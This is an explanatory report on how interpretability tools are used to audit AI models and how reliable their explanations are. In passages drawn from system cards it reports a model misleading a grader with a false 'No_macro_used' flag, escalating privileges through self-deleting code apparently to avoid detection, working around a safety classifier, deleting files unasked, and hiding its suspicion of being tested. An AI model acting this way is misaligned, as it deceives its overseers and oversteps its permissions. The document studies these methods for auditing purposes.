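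This case comes closest to addressing a question that matters for release, which is how far good test results overstate good behaviour in use. Anthropic's answer was tentative. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with harmful requests in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then also be suspicious of a real criminal, and weakening the direction would remove a safeguard that is present in use. The researchers may also have removed only part of the suspicion, because they could not steer much harder without damaging the output.

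Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (2026) reports how often the model seemed to suspect it was being tested. The researchers ran the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in the behavioural audit, and a grader looked for signs of this suspicion. The grader found signs, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model had not mentioned a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary use inside the company, the grader found signs in seven of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores in the scenarios that evoked the most unspoken suspicion. These figures depend on the verbalizer and the grader, and a separate probe agreed with them only weakly.

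### Alarms during the training of Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used SAE features to search for problems that nobody had reported yet. While Mythos Preview was in training, researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. They flagged a transcript if that value would rank in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

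In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

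Here the tool only picks a few transcripts out of a very large number, which is less demanding than explaining them, and a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the alarms had revealed. However, the file searches and the emptied files are also visible in the text, so a language model that read only the transcripts might have flagged the same episodes. To credit the features with these discoveries, one would have to compare the two methods on the same material.

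A third episode, from an earlier version of the model, is harder to judge from what the model wrote. The model lacked permission to edit certain files and found a way to inject code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and gave a plausible reason in a comment, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active.

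If the verbalizer was right, it revealed something that the model's own account hid. Auditors want this most from such a tool, but claims of this kind are also the hardest for them to check. One test would be to tell the model that nobody will compare the files, which removes the stated reason, and count how often it still deletes the code.

The readouts also leave much room for interpretation. When a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model left a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, while the verbalizer's text presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by reading the features as a sign that the model was bypassing a check, but not that it considered this wrong. This interpretation is sensible, but an auditor who had seen only one of the tools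 would have reached a different conclusion.

Strengthening a feature can even have the opposite effect to the one its label implies. In a session where the model was searching for login credentials, the researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", and the model tended to stop and refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad.

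None of these findings appears to have determined whether or how a model was released. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, largely because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The company stated that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it had observed in Opus 4.6 affected its deployment assessment.

### Unstated reasoning about a grader

The best-known case from the Mythos Preview audit comes from a training task that the model had to complete without using macros, which are small stored routines. The model used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions contained explicit reasoning about a grader and how the variable would mislead it, but the model wrote none of this in its output.

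The false variable is visible in the script, and a careful reader would find it suspicious. The internal evidence adds a motive. But the variable is at the top of the script, so the model could have written it while intending to comply, then used a macro and failed to correct the claim. Repeating the experiment could help distinguish these explanations, for instance by telling the model that no automatic check will read the script and seeing whether the variable disappears.

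Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for support in a simpler setting with a different model, Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the edit into a steering vector and applied it at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect.

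So a description of this kind can capture something that influences the model's choice. But the formula was visible in the prompt, and removing it had already shown, without access to the model's internals, that it drove the answers. In the macro case the auditors had no such cue to remove, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote only that the descriptions "suggest" reasoning about a grader. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an outside institute's summary of the system card, instead reports as fact that the model "reasoned internally" about avoiding detection by a grader.

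### Other models

Anthropic has kept looking for this behaviour. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs are now common in audits before release, and researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes similar uses in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Researchers asked whether the model had suspicions of a test, thoughts about a grader or negative emotions that it did not express. No known facts could settle these questions, and Anthropic presented most of the examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

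*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading posted on the forum LessWrong, raises a related doubt. Many of the evaluators in the Opus 4.8 audit belong to the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay claims only that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods allow, not that the model is unsafe. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's NLAs, which are also built from Claude models.

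A much simpler method sometimes explained changes in behaviour better than the tools did. Anthropic tried to find out why Mythos Preview cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often in the later stages of training. It could not trace the change to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often shifted as training went on. In some cases it found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour.

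### Could anyone have guessed the causes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their tool gives auditors a convenient source of hypotheses, which the auditors then test by other methods that may take more resources. If auditors use the tool this way, its occasional false descriptions do little damage.

In August 2026 Karvonen and colleagues objected that the published cases do not support even this. They described the behaviour in four cases from the NLA paper, leaving out the cause. Then they asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best guesses at the cause, and repeated this ten times per model. Opus 4.8 judged whether a guess matched the cause given in the NLA paper. Both guessing models' training data ended before that paper appeared, so they could not have remembered the answers from it.

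| Behaviour | Cause given in the NLA paper | Opus 4.1: right at first guess / within three | Opus 4.5: right at first guess / within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, Russian reply | Translated prompts paired with untranslated responses in training | 9 / 10 of 10 | 3 / 6 of 10 |
| Wrong tool result ignored | The model had already computed the answer | 10 / 10 of 10 | 10 / 10 of 10 |
| Rhyming couplet completed | The model had represented a rhyme word in advance | 2 / 8 of 10 | 7 / 10 of 10 |
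| Wrong answer repeated despite correct reasoning | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 of 10 | 6 / 10 of 10 |

Three of the four people behind this test also worked on the NLA paper, so the criticism comes largely from people with a stake in the tool. The test is still small, and it has a weakness that is hard to avoid. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and their choice of details may have made the guesses easier. The couplet is also weak evidence for or against the tool, because the NLA experiment repeated an earlier finding about another model and was not meant as a discovery.

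How useful a good guess is depends on how hard it is to check. In the Russian case, an auditor with three guesses and access to the training data could have searched for faulty examples straight away. The verbalizer may have saved time, but it was not necessary. For the tool result of 492, the right guess would not have been enough, because deception was also a natural guess and the SAE features seemed to support it. The attribution graph favoured the earlier calculation instead, so internal evidence helped the auditors choose between hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues emphasise a different role for NLAs.

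Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, though they have not measured this. If they are right, they argue, choosing between hypotheses is an important skill to improve. In their main experiment, tools that read activations did not help predict which changes to a prompt would alter a behaviour, but the researchers did not try attribution graphs. They also point out that auditors already have the hypotheses that a model suspects a test or thinks about graders without saying so, so the tool can only support those ideas.

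They do accept that tools can generate useful hypotheses in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for unusual readouts. The alarms during the training of Mythos Preview are an example.

Steering produced the finding in these cards that seems hardest to guess. Anthropic had collected real sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Researchers reran the sessions from just before the action, steering the model with directions for various emotions. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made destructive actions more common, while those for frustration and paranoia made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. Anthropic called the result "somewhat unexpected". It was not among the four cases that Karvonen and colleagues tested, and Anthropic's researchers found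 it by trying many candidate directions, without a written explanation to suggest it.

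## How can an explanation be checked when the model's real reasons are unknown?

Researchers can tell from the tool's log that the coding assistant's report was wrong, but not why. They would need ground truth, an independently known fact to check an explanation against, and nobody has that for a real model's reasons.

Researchers can create ground truth in artificial cases, for example by planting a behaviour in a test model or controlling what the activations contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses a program to fill in the blanks of two fixed templates, one for a story and one for a marketplace. Because the researchers know exactly what each activation can hold, they can score each claim in an explanation. But the scores cover only the content of the activation, not what the model goes on to do with it. For a model awaiting release, auditors have to work with indirect evidence.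 The most obvious kind is that an explanation fits everything they have observed, which is weak evidence.

### Two circuits for the same function

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two ways to build it from simpler steps:

- Circuit A: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), or "at least one, but not both"
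- Circuit B: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), or "only the first, or only the second"

| a | b | A: a OR b | A: a AND b | B: only a | B: only b | Output of either circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible input, so no black-box test could tell the circuits apart. But their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, both steps are on in circuit A and off in circuit B, so someone who could see these steps would know which circuit it was.

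A neural network is harder to read, because its neurons hold numbers of any size. Suppose one neuron adds the two inputs, so that its values on the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2. An analyst who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who uses a cut-off of 1.5 will conclude that it computes AND, and both readings fit the numbers perfectly.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations this freedom allows. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to test every possible sub-network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent from one step to the next, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

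They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate logic circuits and searching the network for places that matched the circuits' steps. Here they set a stricter, causal standard, under which swapping an intermediate value inside the network had to have the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding value in the logic circuit. Even so, 159 matches passed perfectly, including matches for both circuits.

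As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

Nobody can count the valid explanations for a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do far more than four things. But a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

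An explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it may not need to be unique if it only has to lead an auditor to a problem. Uniqueness matters more when a developer retrains the coding assistant and shows that the circuit named in the explanation has gone. If several circuits could have produced the misreports, another one may still be there.

### Readable features in untrained models

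Some tools produce convincing explanations even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the SAEs' features with a standard method, in which a language model labels each feature and then judges whether the tokens marked in various passages fit the label.

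In many settings, especially in the larger models, feature labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. A random network still passes on some of the structure of its input, so a feature might respond to the word "Tuesday" and receive the accurate label "Tuesday". Most features of the random copies responded to only one token or a few, while features of the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything of interest in a trained model, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

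Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. They either fixed those parts at random values or let training move them only slightly from a random start. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They did as well as normal SAEs on a causal test, in which researchers use features to make targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

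In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four types of SAE they tried captured about 71% of the variance, which would normally count as a good reconstruction. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An auditor using SAEs could therefore miss a feature for concealment, which is probably active far less often than one for commas.

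The same gap affects natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an early tool of this type by Chalnev. The tool's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that converting activations to text and back was working. Simple probes classified the same activations better.

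An auditor can guard against this by running the tool on a case where there should be nothing to find. Anthropic did a small check of this kind when it searched the descriptions of the language-switching transcripts for unrelated languages.

### What an intervention can establish

A stronger test is to change the part of the model that the explanation names and see whether the behaviour changes. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one respect. For the coding assistant, these could be a log with three failed tests and a log with none. The auditor runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the first. The auditor then reruns the second prompt, replacing the activation at one place with the saved one. If the assistant now reports failures that aren't in its log, the information at that place can cause it to report failures.

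*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives a common way to score the result:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a score for the answer, in this example "3 tests failed". The "clean" run has the failures in the log, the "corrupted" run doesn't, and the "patched" run has the replacement. If their scores were 4, −2 and 2.5, the patch would have restored 4.5 points of the 6-point difference, or 75%. This number is the paper's "faithfulness" score. It measures a component's effect on the output, so a sentence about that component could still be false even if the score is high.

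The score also depends on which cases the researchers chose. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the score as an average over a population of intervention tests. If an auditor patches only short logs, the score applies only to short logs.

Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, to test whether the behaviour disappears. Steering adds a direction to the activations. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims such experiments can support, and the comparison below largely follows its analysis.

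| Test | What a change in behaviour supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The information at this place can produce the behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether the model needs this place, or has other routes to the same behaviour |
| Ablation | Removing this component in this way changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether it is the only component involved |
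| Steering | Adding this direction gives some control over the behaviour | Whether the model itself uses the direction, and what the direction represents |

The uncertainty about steering is especially large. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on five traits in two models, vectors pointing in clearly different directions had the same effect on behaviour. The vectors reliably changed behaviour as intended, but because many of them worked equally well, their success could not show that any particular one was the model's own representation of the trait.

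Interventions can also put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Suppose that natural activations consist of two numbers and always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then natural. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the natural range, at a distance of about 1.41. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such shifts with three common methods. Many are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others could activate a pathway that ordinary text never activates, and the experiment would then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

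To find out how easily this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four open models. The pathways did nothing on the ordinary test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. One popular method searches automatically for a direction in the model's activations that produces the expected answer when its value is swapped between prompts. On a task with "he" and "she", 81–100% of that method's successes came mainly through the planted pathways, at least when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. Measuring how far the altered activation was from natural ones did not reveal which successes were false.

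Liu and Chen found almost no such cases in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models (0.8% at most), but Qwen2.5-7B did produce candidates. When they had a program search for an intervention that works, it still succeeded after they barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real information. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity later in the model. The danger therefore seems greatest when interventions are found by this kind of search, although their check is unreliable for pathways in which each individual neuron stays within its normal range.

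### Editing a description

With an NLA, the auditor can turn a change in the description itself into an intervention, as in the couplet about a carrot. There Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the difference Δ between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions, and scaled it to the model's own activation:

new h = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α = 0.5 means a push half as long as the activation. At about this strength, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but it switched to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

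They also tried a more precise method, replacing the activation entirely with the one built from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently made the model write "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme. An edit may therefore fail because the description is false, because the NLA reads the wrong layer, or because it reconstructs the activation too roughly. This limits the test's value, since an auditor can count a successful edit as evidence for a description but can hardly count a failed one as evidence against it.

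Even the successes have another possible explanation. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. The experiment with the formula that rewarded even numbers avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" and averaged the vectors from five descriptions. Opus 4.6 then gave more of the odd numbers that the user had asked for, and it answered only with numbers. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" names an odd number, so the vector must have worked through something more general than a preference for certain words.

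That could be the model's belief about what earns a reward, as the researchers suggest, or general caution, which might make the model more inclined to obey the user. One could check by applying the same vector when a user's request conflicts with a system prompt that mentions no reward. The experiment is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers. Outsiders would struggle to repeat it because the effect does not seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

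### Claims that go further than their evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims with a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the ladder of causation. Applied to a model that refuses harmful requests, its three rungs are:

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusals?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse?

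Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues compared the rung that the method could support with the rung that the wording suggested for 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording suggested a higher rung than the method could support. Typically, researchers patched activations and then wrote about "the circuit" for a behaviour, or about what a component "encodes". In 12.4% the gap was two rungs, as when researchers used a successful probe to claim that they knew what the model encodes.

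These figures may be unreliable because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the primary annotation. People defined the rungs and reviewed the examples that guided the model, but only 43 of the claims were checked against the original papers. Seven language models then rated all the claims again. They agreed moderately on the wording (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they may share mistakes because such models learn from much of the same text.

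The result also depends on how researchers use words. The study puts "encodes" on the highest rung, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information. When Joshi and colleagues excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases like this, the share fell to 47.0%. They ask readers not to take the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. It does suggest that someone who reads "the model represents the user as Russian" in an audit report should check which experiment supports the word "represents".

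Auditors often need to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether the assistant would have reported these test results correctly without the company's instruction to be positive. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. But unlike a doctor who wonders whether a patient would have recovered without treatment, an auditor can rerun the same prompt with the same random settings and change a single activation. The rerun shows what that change would have done, but not that the activation represents what the explanation claims.

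### Does the measurement move when it should?

For some questions, auditors have no obvious part of the model to change. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, and nobody can observe the suspicion itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore created conditions that should strengthen or weaken this suspicion in Opus 4.6, and checked whether their measurement of it rose or fell accordingly.

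For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens from the model's responses. A language model grader read the resulting descriptions, and the transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the model had put any suspicion into words.

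The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real use. In a sample of real coding sessions inside the company, the NLA measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and they took this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. The flagged share exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. With only 2 cases in 50, however, the true noise floor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of unstated suspicion.

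A more basic weakness of this comparison is that the NLA may be describing the kind of text the model is reading rather than what the model believes about its own situation. Exam questions are easy to recognize as exam questions. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the text was about tests even though the model was not being tested.

The researchers then steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards it raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it. The questions stayed the same, so their format could not have caused the difference. But the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so some of the increase may only show that the NLA can detect the vector they added.

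Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. The rewriting again changed the format of the text, so the first objection applies here too.

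The measure moved in the predicted direction in every experiment, so it probably tracks something related to suspicion. If it had moved differently, the researchers would have had good reason to distrust it. A more demanding test would separate the model's situation from the topic of the text. For instance, the measure should stay low when a real user asks for help writing an exam, and rise in a disguised test that contains no exam-like language.

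Even if the measure passed that test, its values would not say how strongly a model suspects something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. One reason is the rule that a single flagged token is enough. Suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of a flag, independently of the others. The share of flagged transcripts is then

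1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of tokens sampled. This gives about 1% for 10 tokens, 5% for 50 and 10% for 100. The model is the same in all three cases, and only the researchers' choice of n has changed.

The measure can also miss suspicion of a test that is written in the model's response. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6's responses mentioned a test more often than the NLA measure detected one. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the sentence that mentions a test. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such sentences did not mention a test, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

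They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions with each other. Even that requires some care, because 50 tokens cover most of a short answer and very little of a long one. The 7.6% of turns in which Anthropic found signs of suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview should also be used only for comparison. An auditor cannot tell from that figure alone how often the model believed it was in a test, but a higher figure for a later model, obtained in the same way on the same scenarios, would be a reason to investigate.

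## Why do written explanations of activations contain false claims?

An auditor can check an NLA's claims about the text a model was processing by reading that text. Many of these claims are false. In the experiment with the couplet about a carrot, the descriptions mentioned an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Researchers call this a confabulation, a specific claim that nothing in the text or the activation supports. A false quotation does little harm by itself, since anyone can check it against the prompt. But an NLA also described a step by Claude Mythos Preview as a cleanup to avoid detection, and an auditor has no text to look up that would show whether this was true.

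### Themes, details and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into checkable claims and compared them with the text, though it sometimes made mistakes. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the theme right but falsely claimed that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of a Korean dynasty. As in this example, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text's subject.

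When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were also more likely to be true. However, the ten descriptions are not independent, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to mention exams or tests where there are none, that error would repeat too.

The reconstructor can also serve as a weak check on claims. If a claim matches the activation, deleting it from the description should make the activation harder to rebuild. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

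These patterns hold for claims about the text. Nobody has been able to test whether they also hold for claims about what a model intends or believes, the claims auditors care about most. It is unclear even whether "to avoid detection" should count as a theme or a detail.

### How the error rate changes during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the quality of the writing declined. The flat rate surprised them a little, because true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones, so one might have expected training to favour true claims.

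Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the recipe on three smaller open models and got a worse result. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects. They also tested four finished NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text did not support 76–93% of their claims. This figure includes claims that the text neither confirms nor contradicts, so the share of false claims may be lower. The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, so both may be right about the NLAs they examined, but neither found that training removes confabulation.

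In one example from Lek and colleagues, the source text said that the performer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly described the passage as being about someone's real name, but it contained the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

The descriptions were still informative. When another language model was given only a description from one of the released NLAs, it picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. A description can evidently convey a lot about a text even when most of its individual claims lack support.

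### Identifying an activation and describing it

A description can identify an activation without being true, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues. Similarly, "the dentist in the red coat" will lead you to the right person at a party even if she is a lawyer, as long as nobody else is wearing a red coat.

The geometry of the training objective shows how little a false detail costs. Training measures the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. Call this error e, and suppose that changing one word in the description moves the rebuilt activation by a small distance d. If it moves directly away from the real activation, the error grows by d. If it moves at right angles to the existing error, Pythagoras' theorem gives

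new error = √(e² + d²) ≈ e + d² ÷ (2e)

An edit 5% as large as the existing error (e = 1, d = 0.05) increases that error by only about 0.125%.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large, two unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. A small edit to the description therefore barely changes the reconstruction error, whether it makes a true claim false or a false claim true. But if the description is about a different text and moves the reconstruction by d = 1, the error rises by 41%. Training therefore pushes the verbalizer strongly towards the right subject but only weakly towards the right details.

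### One false word against a whole false description

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, measured this effect in a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment used one activation from near the end of each of 40 real chatbot conversations. A separate language model changed one claim in the NLA's description of each activation and left nearly everything else the same. In one description, for example, it changed the user's question about "trademark" compliance to one about "copyright". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the version that came closer to the real activation counted as the better match.

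This procedure favours the NLA. The reconstructor was trained on the verbalizer's descriptions, and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader of the description never sees. Even so, the original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. The uncertainty range is 47% to 73%, based on usable results from 35 conversations. The original beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

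The draft reports the errors as angles. On average, the reconstruction missed the real activation by 22 degrees. A one-word edit moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, so the formula predicts an increase of

1.6² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 0.058 degrees

The measured increase for a false rival was 0.06 degrees, very close to the prediction. The match is partly luck, because the edit was not exactly perpendicular, and a tilt of two degrees would change the result by about as much as the whole predicted effect. Still, the predicted effect was the right size. The description of another conversation added 23.86 degrees, roughly 400 times as much as the false rival.

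Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as the false claim did. So an auditor who ranked descriptions by reconstruction error would tend to prefer a false statement in the NLA's own wording to an accurate paraphrase.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because the experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found support for only about 7% of the claims made by what appears to be the same NLA. If "trademark" was already wrong, the experiment compared two false claims, and there is no reason to expect better than chance. The result may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. The angles do not depend on this assumption, since they show that a small edit changes the error very little whichever version is true.

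### Where the false details come from

The geometry explains why false details survive training. One likely reason the verbalizer writes them at all is that it learns to be specific before it has specific information. In the warm start, it imitates summaries that contain names and quotations, written by a model that has read the text. The verbalizer sees only one activation, which may not contain such details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that probes on a Qwen model recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to include a name in a certain kind of sentence will probably make up a plausible one when the activation doesn't contain it.

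The warm start has a lasting influence. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) gave an NLA a warm start on implausible claims. It reached nearly the normal FVE, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible at the end of training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, for the normal NLA, the share of claims that a judge found plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning.

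False details may also help the reconstructor. For example, the title "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" conveys "Korean", "historical" and "official records" in three words, even if the text never mentions it. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims.

In an extreme case, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code that uses false wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found this in all five standard runs with artificial texts whose contents were fully known. The reconstruction depended on certain false words, but most of that dependence disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor was used. Private codes are a less likely explanation for the trademark result. When an outside model rewrote descriptions without changing their meaning, this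 typically damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting another conversation's description did. However, about one rewrite in twenty did much more damage, and a reader could not have told which ones from the text.

### Repair 1: describing a range of activations

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed changing the reconstructor's task. The standard reconstructor gives a single answer, so it can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities but doesn't reduce the average squared error of a reconstructor that guesses "right". With the description, the error is 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the four possible errors are 0, 4,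 2 and 2, which also average 2.

In the Flow-NLA version, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", and the verbalizer gets a reward for including it. The program adds up the errors over many noise levels, so the reward depends on the whole range of activations that fit the description.

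The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text did not support. Anthropic has not released an NLA for Apertus.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard recipe, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | n/a | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA also had fewer writing defects, and its descriptions were about as informative on most tests. On two of the three models, it was worse at conveying whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The method makes training more complicated, and the researchers had to abandon their first version of the reward.

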